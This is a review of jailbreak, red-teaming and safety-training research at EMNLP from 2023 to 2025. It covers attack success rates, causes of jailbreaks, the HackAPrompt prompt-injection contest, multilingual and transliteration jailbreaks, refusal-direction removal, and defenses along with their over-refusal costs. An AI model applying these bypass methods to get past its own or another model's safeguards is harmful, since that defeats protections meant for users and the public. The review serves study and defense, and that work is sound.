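# Jailbreak and safety-training papers at EMNLP, 2023–2025

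## Jailbreaks, safety training and the first papers at EMNLP 2023

The Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) is one of the main yearly conferences on how computers process human language. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) publishes its proceedings. Since 2023, a growing number of its papers have dealt with jailbreaks and defenses against them. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse.

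A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Pretraining doesn't teach it to refuse requests, so developers add safety training afterwards. People or other models compare candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the preferred ones, which are refusals for harmful requests and useful answers for acceptable ones. In these papers, an "aligned model" is a model that has had this training, and the term implies nothing more about its values. Defenses often cause over-refusal, where a model also refuses harmless requests.

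Red teaming means probing a model for harmful behavior in order to fix it. A red teamer and a malicious user may type exactly the same thing but use the result differently. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early red-teaming effort on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models trained with human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew, an encouraging result that the following year's jailbreaks complicated.

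Most of the 2023 work on jailbreaks and red teaming discussed here appeared in Findings, the second of EMNLP's two tiers of accepted papers, after the main conference. Findings began in 2020. That year's program chairs wanted its papers to be original, well written and methodologically sound, but did not require high perceived impact. *EMNLP Findings* (2020), an open letter to the chairs, asks whether reviewers could apply these criteria without influencing the ranking of papers for the main conference. The preface to the first volume, ACL's *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2020), calls it a "companion" to the conference, for strong work that the chairs had not selected for the main program. In 2023, EMNLP received 4,909 submissions and accepted 1,047 for the main conference and 1,060 for Findings, according to the chairs' message in ACL's *Findings of the Association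 for Computational Linguistics* (2023). Findings papers draw fewer citations, though the Slovak research institute KInIT, in *Quality of ACL "Findings"*, rates them as comparable to papers at conferences one rank below EMNLP.

### How to read an attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers when attacked. The judge that decides whether the model answered may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another model.

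If a model answers 120 of 200 harmful requests without a defense and 6 with it, the share it answers falls from 60% to 3%. Researchers can correctly report this as a fall of 57 percentage points or as a fall of 95% (57 divided by 60).

Both figures also depend on the judge. Suppose the judge reads only the opening of each reply, and that with the defense on, 24 replies open with an apology and then give the harmful help anyway. The judge would count these as refusals, but a careful reader would count 30 successes instead of 6, making the defended rate 15% and the relative reduction 75%. A judge can also overcount successes. If the judge counted everything short of a refusal as a success, and 40 of the 120 undefended answers were evasive or useless, then the true starting rate was 40% and the defense removed 37 points, not 57.

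The attack success rate doesn't measure over-refusal, so a model that refuses everything scores 0%, the best possible result. Suppose the same defense raises refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 25%, and one request in a thousand is a jailbreak attempt. Out of 100,000 requests, the defense then prevents 57 harmful answers and refuses about 23,000 more harmless requests. These figures are invented, but real services receive mostly harmless requests, so a modest rise in over-refusal can outweigh a large fall in attack success.

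### Two explanations of why safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, proposed two causes of jailbreaks: competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Later EMNLP papers build on this explanation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model for several things at once: continuing text plausibly, following instructions and staying safe. Usually these agree. An attacker can word a request so that a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very improbable continuation of the text, and then safety may lose. The conflict is already there in the training formula. In OpenAI's method for InstructGPT, on which GPT-4 builds, training maximizes roughly

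reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

where the reward reflects human preferences and the developer chooses the weights β and γ. The last two terms pull the model back toward what it was before. Wei and colleagues conclude that more data or a larger model would not remove the problem, since it lies in what the training optimizes.

Mismatched generalization occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore understand a request in an unusual form, such as an obscure encoding, but fail to refuse it because safety training didn't cover that form. Scale can make this worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read one such encoding, so attackers could not exploit it, but the more capable GPT-4 could read it and sometimes complied.

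The tests covered GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. For each of 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red teaming, at least one attack succeeded on each model. On 317 further requests, at least one attack succeeded for 96% on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. These results establish that both models were vulnerable, but the evidence for the two proposed causes is weaker. To test competing objectives, Wei and colleagues changed the one element of an attack that should matter if their explanation was right. On GPT-4, one attack then succeeded on two of the 32 requests instead of seven, and another on none instead of eight. Both drops fit the explanation, but the numbers are small, and because both companies keep their training secret, the researchers could confirm it only indirectly.

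Their measurement was unusually careful for the time. They read more than 5,500 replies themselves and sorted them into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. They did not grade whether on-topic answers were accurate or useful, so a "success" means that the model failed to refuse, not that its answer could cause harm. They also ran a harmless control request through each attack. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but it also refused the harmless request when it was placed in the same role-play prompts. Attack success rates alone would therefore overstate how well the defense worked.

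The main recommendation for defenders is what Wei and colleagues call "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter cannot flag content it is unable to process.

### The precursor: red teaming by machine

EMNLP's own work in this area starts a year earlier, at the 2022 main conference, with *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Until then, researchers had mostly found chatbots' failures by paying people to write test questions. This team, mainly from DeepMind, had one language model write the questions and the target chatbot answer them. A classifier trained to recognize offensive text then picked out the bad replies. The target was a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher.

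Of half a million generated questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model writing the questions for provoking offense, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word and exploited the same weakness. An attack can succeed often without finding a wide range of failures, so later attack papers that report only the success rate leave out how varied the failures were.

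The classifier matters as much as the question-writer. Perez and colleagues warn that such classifiers are often inaccurate or biased, and when failures are rare, even a small error rate can account for a large share of them. If the classifier had wrongly flagged 2% of the inoffensive replies (a hypothetical figure), about half of the 18,444 failures would have been false alarms. Later jailbreak papers have the same problem whenever they use a model as the judge.

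None of this was jailbreaking by the definition used here, because the Gopher chatbot had no safety training to defeat. It was a pretrained model with a written prompt describing how it should behave. The later papers used the same loop of generating, answering and judging, which researchers could apply to aligned models as soon as these became widely available.

### HackAPrompt

The most visible EMNLP paper in this area in 2023, *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), returned to human attackers. It reported on a public competition that drew over 2,800 people from more than 50 countries and collected over 600,000 adversarial prompts. The paper appeared in the main conference and won the Best Theme Paper award. Its cover page describes the award as "1 of 4909", but that figure counts submissions to all tracks. The theme track, on large language models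 and the future of the field, was one of several with more than 200 submissions.

Contestants faced ten challenges. Each was a prompt template like those companies use in products, containing an instruction, such as translating a sentence, and a gap for the user's text. Contestants had to fill the gap with text that made the model ignore its task and produce a fixed, harmless target phrase or, in some challenges, reveal a hidden key. They could use OpenAI's GPT-3 or ChatGPT, or Google's open model FlanT5-XXL. Harder challenges and shorter prompts earned more points, and points doubled for ChatGPT. In the organizers' example, a 500-token prompt that succeeded against ChatGPT on a challenge of difficulty 3 earned 2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000 points.

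Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within days. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis. The success rates need care, because there are two and they differ by a factor of ten:

| Dataset | Prompts | Successful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground (trial attempts) | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
| Submissions (entered for points) | 41,596 | 34,641 | 83.2% |

The first figure includes every failed experiment, and the second is high because people tested their prompts before entering them. Neither measures how vulnerable a model is to a typical attacker, and neither is readily comparable to an attack success rate over a fixed list of requests. The figures do support the finding that persistent people got past nearly every template. Schulhoff and colleagues conclude from this that defenses written into the prompt "do not work", which seems fair for the templates and models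 of early 2023.

The organizers chose a harmless target phrase because a program could check for it automatically and contestants never had to produce anything dangerous, which also made the data easier to release. But safety training doesn't teach models to refuse a harmless phrase. A contestant who extracted it had overridden the developer's instructions, a weakness usually called prompt injection, without necessarily overcoming the model's refusal of harmful requests. The organizers treat jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection and use the phrase as a proxy, arguing that someone who can force a model to produce an arbitrary phrase may be able to force toxic text too. That may be true, but an aligned model is trained to resist producing toxic text, and the contest didn't measure that extra resistance.

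The results by model also suggest that the contest was not testing refusal. Playground success rates were 8% for FlanT5-XXL and 7% for both ChatGPT and GPT-3, although OpenAI had put much more work into making ChatGPT refuse. A test of refusal would probably have produced a wider gap. This is weak evidence, because contestants chose their own models and the double points drew effort toward ChatGPT.

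Harmful use also depends on whether an answer is correct, complete and better than what a search engine offers, and the contest could not measure any of this by checking for a fixed phrase. In one respect it was too strict, because a reply that contained the phrase and then rambled on counted as a failure, though a rambling answer to a dangerous question might still be dangerous.

### A defense by fine-tuning

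Deng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models*, published in Findings, turned automated red teaming into a training method. They found that prompts a model wrote by imitating human examples scored as more harmful than two earlier prompt collections on all four models they tested. Their defense trains the target model in rounds, concentrating on the attacks that still work. In each round, they test the model on a set of attack prompts, generate new prompts similar to those that succeed, and fine-tune the model to refuse the new prompts. They then test it again.

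They tried it on two sizes of Alpaca-LoRA, an open model trained to follow instructions but not specifically for safety. GPT-3.5 scored each reply from 0 (harmless) to 10. The table gives average scores before and after, with the range across three training sets of different sizes.

| Model | Test prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Same kind as in training | 8.49 | 0.01–0.06 |
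| | Hand-written, earlier study | 6.63 | 1.96–2.14 |
| | Machine-written, earlier study | 4.12 | 0.93–1.69 |
| 13 billion parameters | Same kind as in training | 8.30 | 0.25–2.97 |
| | Hand-written, earlier study | 6.33 | 1.06–4.57 |
| | Machine-written, earlier study | 3.44 | 1.25–1.83 |

The near-zero scores come from test prompts made in the same way as the training prompts, so they are weak evidence of how the models would respond to a new attacker. The hand-written prompts are a better test. On those, the smaller model's score fell by about 70% and the larger model's by 28% to 83%. This gap is consistent with mismatched generalization, in which refusal transfers incompletely to prompts unlike those in training.

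The larger model did worst with the largest training set. Deng and colleagues discuss overfitting as a cause of such reversals. After several rounds, the model would refuse and then continue into stray text, which the judge scored as harmful. Generating fresh prompts in every round reduced this problem but did not eliminate it, so some of the remaining "harm" is probably a measurement artifact. An average score also differs from an attack success rate, because a mean of 2 could mean that every reply was slightly harmful or that one in five was as harmful as possible.

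The team checked its judge on 50 harmful replies and 50 refusals and reports a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 1.00, or three mistakes in 100. But plainly harmful replies are easy to tell from stock refusals, and the sample had no half-compliant answers, on which judges tend to disagree.

They ran five standard question-answering and reasoning benchmarks to see whether the defense damaged the model, and most scores barely changed. The exceptions were the smaller model's results on CB and COPA. Its accuracy on CB fell from 0.589 to 0.536 with one training set but rose to 0.625 with another, so the defense had no consistent effect there. On COPA it fell from 0.870 to 0.807 with one training set, though 0.807 may be a misprint for 0.870, since every other COPA score has a zero in the third decimal place. They did not test for over-refusal, which is the obvious risk when every training example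 ends in a refusal. The benchmarks are no substitute for that test, because benchmark software typically compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers. A model that had begun to refuse ordinary questions in conversation could therefore keep its score.

Other 2023 papers extended automated testing. *ASSERT* (Mei, Levy and Wang, 2023, Findings) generated varied safety scenarios, including paraphrases, and found error rates of up to 19% in the adversarial settings. *AART* (Radharapu, 2023) described a reusable pipeline for building such tests for new products. *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023, Findings) examined whether jailbreaks could extract personal information from ChatGPT.

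### Did the calendar keep jailbreak papers out?

This is a short list for a conference with more than 2,000 accepted papers, and the two best-known jailbreak papers of the year are missing from it, probably because of timing. The call for papers, ACL's *EMNLP 2023* (2023), set June 23 as the deadline for direct submissions. Wei and colleagues posted their preprint on July 5, 12 days after the deadline. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) posted *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* on July 27, almost five weeks after the deadline.

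The comparison is weaker than it looks because preprint dates in the summer of 2023 partly reflect where papers were submitted. ACL's author guidelines then barred authors from posting a version under their own names from one month before the deadline until the decision, which for EMNLP 2023 meant from May 23 to October 6. A paper first posted under its authors' names in July was therefore not an EMNLP paper that year, if they followed the rule. EMNLP papers appeared online before and after this period. The reference list in Deng and colleagues dates the privacy preprint by Li and colleagues to April, and *ASSERT* went online on October 14, eight days after the decisions.

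The date the work was done is a better test. Wei and colleagues picked the publicly shared jailbreaks for their experiments on April 13, ten weeks before the EMNLP deadline, so they could plausibly have submitted there, but their paper went to NeurIPS. Zou and colleagues may well have finished too late for EMNLP, though the July date doesn't settle the question. ChatGPT had been public for less than seven months when EMNLP submissions closed, which explains some of the thin showing but not the most influential case.

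Another possible reason is that the call for papers had no subject area for safety or security. It listed more than two dozen areas, from discourse to speech, and the closest was "Ethics in NLP", so someone with a finished jailbreak paper in the spring of 2023 had no obvious place at EMNLP to send it.

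## EMNLP 2024: safety across languages, persuasion, and defenses

Researchers were publishing much more on safety by EMNLP 2024, which took place in Miami that November. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, counted 34 safety papers from 2023 and 153 from 2024 across ACL's conferences and workshops. The EMNLP papers included several new defenses, as well as work on how a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in another language.

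### Why English safety training carries over only in part

This is largely the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described. Pretraining gives a model some command of many languages, but most safety training data is in English or Chinese. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four models in ten languages. Yong and colleagues reprint its figures for ChatGPT, whose answers were harmless 99.0% of the time in English, 91.9% in Chinese and 62.6% in Bengali.

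*The Language Barrier* (2024) tested translated safety data as a remedy, using a public collection of human preference judgments. Training in high-resource languages (those with plenty of text for pretraining) made the model less harmful, but training in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement. This suggests that a lack of safety examples was not the whole problem. The model was probably too weak in these languages to learn much from the translated examples, since it also followed ordinary instructions poorly in them.

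*MPO* (2025) measured how strongly three models favored a safe answer over an unsafe one in six languages. The preference was clearly weaker in the lower-resource languages, but the test examples were machine-translated from English, and bad translations could account for some of the difference.

In an EMNLP 2024 main conference paper, Al Ghanim and colleagues found that models that stayed safe when prompted in standard Arabic script gave harmful answers when the Arabic was written in Latin letters, as many native speakers write it online.

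### Training against harm in many languages

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), from the AI company Cohere and its research lab, wrote *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, another main-conference paper. They paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write 7,419 harmful prompts. The writers labeled a prompt "global" if people anywhere would recognize the harm, and "local" if recognizing it took cultural or historical knowledge. One local prompt, in Filipino, asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group that the education system has left out, shouldn't go to school. About a third of the prompts were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

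That was too little to train on, so Cohere's Command R+ model rewrote 100 prompts per language into many variants. Two models answered each variant, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. The main training mixture had 35,457 examples. About 15% were on safety, and the rest were ordinary requests.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Aya 23, in six of the languages (all but Serbian and Filipino) and compared two methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the preferred answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the rejected answer too. For each pair, it minimizes

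−log σ(β × [log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

where p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before DPO, β is a constant that the developer chooses, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value falls as the preferred answer gains ground on the rejected one, compared with where the two started.

Fine-tuning alone cut harmful answers by 56.6%, and fine-tuning followed by DPO cut them by 54.7%. On ordinary requests, the first model beat the base model in 67.4% of comparisons and the second in 71%, so safety training didn't reduce general usefulness here, although the base model remained the best translator. DPO alone reduced harm less and won only 48% of its comparisons. On the native speakers' own prompts, harm fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but by only 32.1% in French, where local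 harm rose.

Training on local examples alone cut global harm by 77.8%, more than training on global examples alone (66.2%) or both kinds together (64.3%). Aakanksha and colleagues see this as a sign that learning carries over between the two kinds of harm. That doesn't explain why adding global examples made the reduction smaller, and they leave the question to further research.

 GPT-4 made all of these decisions about harm, and native speakers who checked a sample found roughly twice as much of it.

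| Model | Harmful, by GPT-4 | Harmful, by human raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% |
| DPO only | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% |

Human raters judged the model with both kinds of training about as harmful as GPT-4 had judged the base model. The two sets of ratings are closer on the relative improvement, which was 46% by the human ratings and 53% by GPT-4's. The paper calls the agreement between them high, but two raters who labeled the base model's answers harmful at random, as often as the humans and GPT-4 did, would agree 47% of the time.

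In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, a Findings paper, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models with DPO on English data alone and tested them in 17 languages. The data consisted of 24,576 prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. It fell from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya 23. These larger models probably improved less because the researchers adjusted under 2% of their parameters. All the models became somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure, and the larger ones mostly became more repetitive.

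Their explanation for the transfer is fairly convincing. They trained a simple classifier on English comments to find the pattern in mGPT's activations associated with toxicity, then searched for individual neurons whose output matched it. Of 196,608 neurons, 36 both matched and were active on prompts that lead to toxic text. Some of them raised the probability of related words in several languages at once. Turning these 36 down by hand cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, and DPO also turned them down.

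Transfer also depended on how closely mGPT's internal representation of a language matched its representation of English. A measure of this match had a 0.73 correlation with the drop in toxicity. Transfer worked well for Spanish, Dutch and other relatives of English, and was weakest for Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech.

These results don't show that English refusal training will transfer equally well. The models were continuing a piece of text and only had to avoid toxic words. To refuse, a model has to recognize a harmful request that may contain no toxic words, then give a different kind of answer. That might explain the difference, but Yong and colleagues, whose team includes two of the toxicity paper's three authors, treat it as an open question.

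### How much safety research is only about English?

Their survey, published at the EMNLP 2025 main conference, covers all ACL conferences and workshops from 2020 to 2024. They searched for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety" and labeled nearly 300 papers by topic and language. They discarded 28% as unrelated to language-model safety, and their yearly counts add up to 218 papers. On papers that two people labeled, average agreement scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.96.

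| Year | English only | Other or several languages | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

They describe the language gap as widening. The gap did grow in number of papers, from 5 to 83, but the English-only share hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appears in about a tenth as many papers as English. Half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never name the language they study, while all the papers that aren't English-only do. Companies do little better. Of 24 top-ranked models with published reports, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described multilingual safety training and red teaming.

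The keyword search probably missed some work, since a paper on toxicity or hate speech may not contain either keyword. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a later review, criticizes this survey and others for lacking a formal protocol with explicit research questions and criteria for including papers. The criticism seems a little harsh, since Yong and colleagues state their venues, search terms and labeling scheme.

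Their easiest recommendation to adopt is for conferences to publish the languages that authors can already list when they submit papers. They also want theme tracks and shared tasks on multilingual safety. They recommend that researchers report a model's score in its worst language alongside its average. ChatGPT beat Google's PaLM 2 on average harmlessness, 85.6 to 82.2, but its lowest score in any language was 62.6, compared with 70.1 for PaLM 2. Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. They also want tests to include the mixed and informal language that people use, and native speakers to help write and check training data that reflects local ideas of harm.

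### Persuasion

Zeng and colleagues published the best-known paper on persuasion at ACL 2024, not EMNLP. They found that aligned models often comply with harmful requests that use ordinary human persuasion techniques. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, EMNLP 2024) cites this work but does not include persuasion among the five attacks it uses to test its defense.

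### Alignment-Enhanced Decoding

*Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a main-conference paper, intervenes while the model is choosing each word, whereas many defenses of the time altered the user's prompt or tried to detect harmful prompts. The method is based on the idea of competing objectives, in which an attack sets a model's helpfulness against its safety. If this is right, openings such as "Sure" and "Sorry" should both become plausible under attack, and the model's list of likely next words should grow.

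The Competitive Index measures this growth. The method takes the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a fixed total and counts them. It then divides this count, S, by the largest count seen on harmless prompts, Sₜ:

I = S / Sₜ

An index above 1 is a warning. In one example from Llama 2, the most likely word had a probability of 89% after a harmless greeting but only 26% under attack.

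Next, the model scores the possible words again, this time given only its reply so far and not the user's prompt. Liu and colleagues call this self-evaluation. Because the attack text is absent, the new scores can reflect the content of the reply. At the first word, however, there is no reply yet to base them on.

The method then mixes the two sets of logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next word):

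new logits = (1 − c) × original logits + c × second logits

c = σ(Sₜ × (I − I₂ − B))

Here I₂ is the index for the second set and B is a constant. Sₜ × I is the number of candidate words, so c depends on the difference between the counts for the two lists. Suppose Sₜ is 20 and B is 0.5. With 50 candidates in the original list and 15 in the second, c is σ(25), or almost 1, and the second logits almost entirely replace the original ones. With 3 and 5 candidates, c is σ(−12), or almost 0, and the original logits barely change.

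In between, the safer word scores higher once c is large enough. For example, if the original logits are 8 for "Sure" and 6 for "Sorry", and the second logits are 4 and 9, "Sorry" scores higher when c exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. (These numbers are invented.) This works only if the second logits favor the safer word. The method adjusts only the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words).

The tests used GCG and AutoDAN, two attacks that search automatically for effective text, and two simpler attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model refused, without and with the defense.

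| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | In-context attack | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 75.5 → 92.5 | 43.5 → 79.5 | 100 → 100 | 54.0 → 91.0 |
| Vicuna | 60.0 → 93.6 | 45.5 → 76.3 | 0 → 95.0 | 43.6 → 70.0 |
| Llama 3 | 73.3 → 85.0 | 74.0 → 90.0 | 96.0 → 100 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Gemma | 62.0 → 80.0 | 22.0 → 34.0 | 92.0 → 98.0 | 92.0 → 94.0 |
| Guanaco | 66.0 → 86.0 | 40.0 → 76.0 | 100 → 100 | 89.0 → 89.0 |

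Refusal rates rose or held steady everywhere, but the paper's "near 100%" overstates them, since Gemma still failed to refuse two-thirds of the AutoDAN attacks. The claim to beat every rival defense is also wrong for GCG, because a filter for unnatural text stopped all of those attacks on all five models. That filter scores 0% on plain harmful requests to Llama 2, even though Llama 2 refuses 100% of them with no defense. The researchers apparently counted only the filter's own rejections, which makes the comparison unfair to the filter.

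The judge is a bigger problem because it counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a long list, including some as common as "As a" and "I must". It therefore misses harmful help that follows a warning containing one of these phrases, and a defense that changes only the first 30 tokens could plausibly produce such replies.

Over-refusal looks low. Refusals of harmless prompts increased by two percentage points or less in every case but one, Guanaco on everyday instructions, where they rose from 2% to 8%. But the harmless prompts came from the same three datasets that the researchers used to set Sₜ, and two of those consist of exam and arithmetic questions, which few models would mistake for harmful requests. Generation took about 4% longer per token on the two models reported, compared with 18% and 46% longer when the model was asked to check its own finished answer.

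### Editing the model instead

The defense by Zhao and colleagues, published in Findings, permanently changes the model. They first tested which layers (a model's successive stages of computation) are needed for refusal and found that most are near the beginning. They then identified late layers that tended to produce harmful words under attack, and adjusted the early layers, plus a few in the middle, so that these late layers would produce refusals.

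Before editing, the five attacks succeeded 85% to 100% of the time on Mistral, a model with weak safety training. After editing, they succeeded 11.3% of the time on average. On Llama 2, no attack succeeded more than 0.9% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left Mistral's rates between 34% and 71%. Helpfulness on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, fell from 7.26 to 7.08 for Mistral and from 6.55 to 6.48 for Llama 2.

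Zhao and colleagues don't report an over-refusal rate, although they had reason to measure one. When they edited only early layers, Mistral resisted attacks better but its helpfulness fell to 6.64, which they attribute to oversensitivity to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They also don't report how much compute the method uses. Editing should add nothing to the time per answer, but each new model needs its own analysis. They write in their conclusion that the method requires no adversarial samples, yet they generated 500 adversarial prompts to choose the late layers.

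Neither paper reports a test against an attacker who knew of the defense and designed the attack around it, though Zhao and colleagues warn that such attacks may defeat earlier defenses. Alignment-Enhanced Decoding may be vulnerable even to attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Its weakest result was with Gemma under AutoDAN, where only 1% of index readings exceeded twice the threshold, compared with 83% for Vicuna. The defense can do little against an attack that never triggers the index.

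Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game*, came closer to testing an informed attacker. They set two language models against each other for ten rounds, one revising failed attacks and the other revising a safety instruction that precedes the user's request. Their final tests included attacks refined with lessons from the last round. They also measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts designed to catch overcautious models, after using 50 of its 250 prompts to teach the defense what not to refuse. The method needs no retraining, and the attack success rate rose by an average of only 2.86% when the team moved an instruction developed on one model to the others. But the attacker learned by trial and error, which is a weaker test than letting it read the instruction.

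## EMNLP 2025: a safety submission area, studies of refusal, and the comparison with other venues

EMNLP 2025, held in Suzhou, China, in November, had a separate submission area for safety. ACL's *First Call for Papers* for the conference listed "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" first among its topics, apart from "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness". The area was probably new, since the 2023 call had only an ethics area, and ACL's *EMNLP 2024* call opened with computational social science and had no safety area among its first nine topics. The 2025 list also put other recent subjects, such as AI agents, near the top, so the order probably reflects what the organizers expected people to submit.

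The available acceptance figures cover only the whole conference, so they don't show how safety papers fared against the rest. OpenAccept's statistics page, *Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP)*, lists 8,174 submissions, with 22.2% accepted to the main conference and 17.3% to Findings. These rates are approximate because some of the 8,174 papers never reached EMNLP's chairs. Authors now submit to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared reviewing system, and commit to a conference only after they have their reviews.

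The four 2025 studies described below all appeared in Findings.

### DeepRefusal

Arditi and colleagues had reported at NeurIPS 2024 that refusal in open models depends largely on a single direction in the activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer. To find this refusal direction, researchers average the activations on harmful prompts and subtract the average on harmless ones:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

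They do this at many layers and positions and keep the candidate that works best. Adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful ones. Removal means subtracting the part of an activation h that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ · h)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If h were (3, 4) and r̂ were (1, 0), h′ would be (0, 4).

Removing the refusal direction requires access to a model's internals, but jailbreak prompts seem to have a similar effect without that access. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that activations line up less with the refusal direction when the prompt is a jailbreak. Their defense, DeepRefusal, removes the direction at random layers and token positions while fine-tuning the model to refuse, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on it. The method selects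 each layer with probability p, then each token position within a selected layer with the same probability. At the preferred setting of p = 0.5, it removes the direction at about a quarter of all combinations of layer and token position.

DeepRefusal also addresses a second weakness. Safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. Some training examples therefore start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The team used 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 ordinary ones and 500 harmless prompts of a kind that models often refuse by mistake. Training took about 45 minutes on one processor.

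The results for Llama 3 show what each part contributes. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Refusal training | Refusal direction removed | Harmful opening supplied | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.5 | 82.7 | 62.0 |
| With harmful openings | 77.7 | 3.0 | 50.0 |
| With random removal | 0.0 | 83.7 | 50.0 |
| With both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Each kind of training stopped the attack it imitated but did almost nothing against the other. The GCG column is more encouraging because the two kinds together stopped an attack that neither imitates and neither stopped alone.

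Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal reduces attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. This must be a relative reduction, since the published rates average only 63.3% without the defense. They average 5.7% with it, a fall of 58 percentage points, or 91% in relative terms. Two results were much worse than this average. Mistral still answered 73.5% of harmful requests disguised as programming tasks, down from 86.5%, while an earlier defense, CircuitBreaker, reduced the rate to 15.4%. Llama 2 answered 36.9% of requests when the researchers recalculated the refusal direction on the defended model and removed it.

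On Llama 3, over-refusal (the share of harmless prompts refused) rose from 20.0% to 28.5% to 49.5% as the team raised p from 0 to 0.5 to 1. The team writes that the method doesn't significantly increase over-refusal, but gives no over-refusal rates for the undefended models. Compared with plain refusal training, DeepRefusal refused fewer harmless prompts on three models and more on Gemma (30.5% against 20.0%). The test prompts came from the same two collections as the 500 training prompts, which probably makes the method's results look better than they would on other prompts.

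General knowledge and arithmetic scores mostly held up, but MT-Bench scores fell on all four models, by 0.38 to 0.95 points out of ten. The comparison with CircuitBreaker on arithmetic looks unreliable. The paper reports that CircuitBreaker cut Llama 3's score from 75.44 to 42.84, but it lists the same knowledge and arithmetic scores for CircuitBreaker on Mistral as on Llama 3, and on Mistral they are close to the undefended model's. Someone probably copied the Mistral numbers into the Llama 3 row.

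DeepRefusal also protected Llama 3 against harmful prompts translated into Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, cutting attack success rates from 20–29% to below 1% without any added training data for those languages. This transfer was much better than most of the 2024 results suggested it would be.

### What the refusal direction is made of

A single direction can switch refusal on and off without explaining why the model refuses. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to break it into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features:

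activation ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + … + b

Each v is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that feature on the current text, and b is a constant. There are 8 or 32 times as many features here as dimensions in the activation, but training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any given text. The few active features often correspond to recognizable concepts, such as violence or drugs.

The team studied Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. At each layer, they took the ten features closest to the refusal direction and estimated how much each affected the opening word of a refusal. They kept the 20 most influential across all layers and checked that turning these down made the model stop refusing. Selecting features only by their effect on the opening word worked poorly because refusal is a property of the whole reply. Selecting them only by closeness to the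 refusal direction worked on Llama but not on Gemma.

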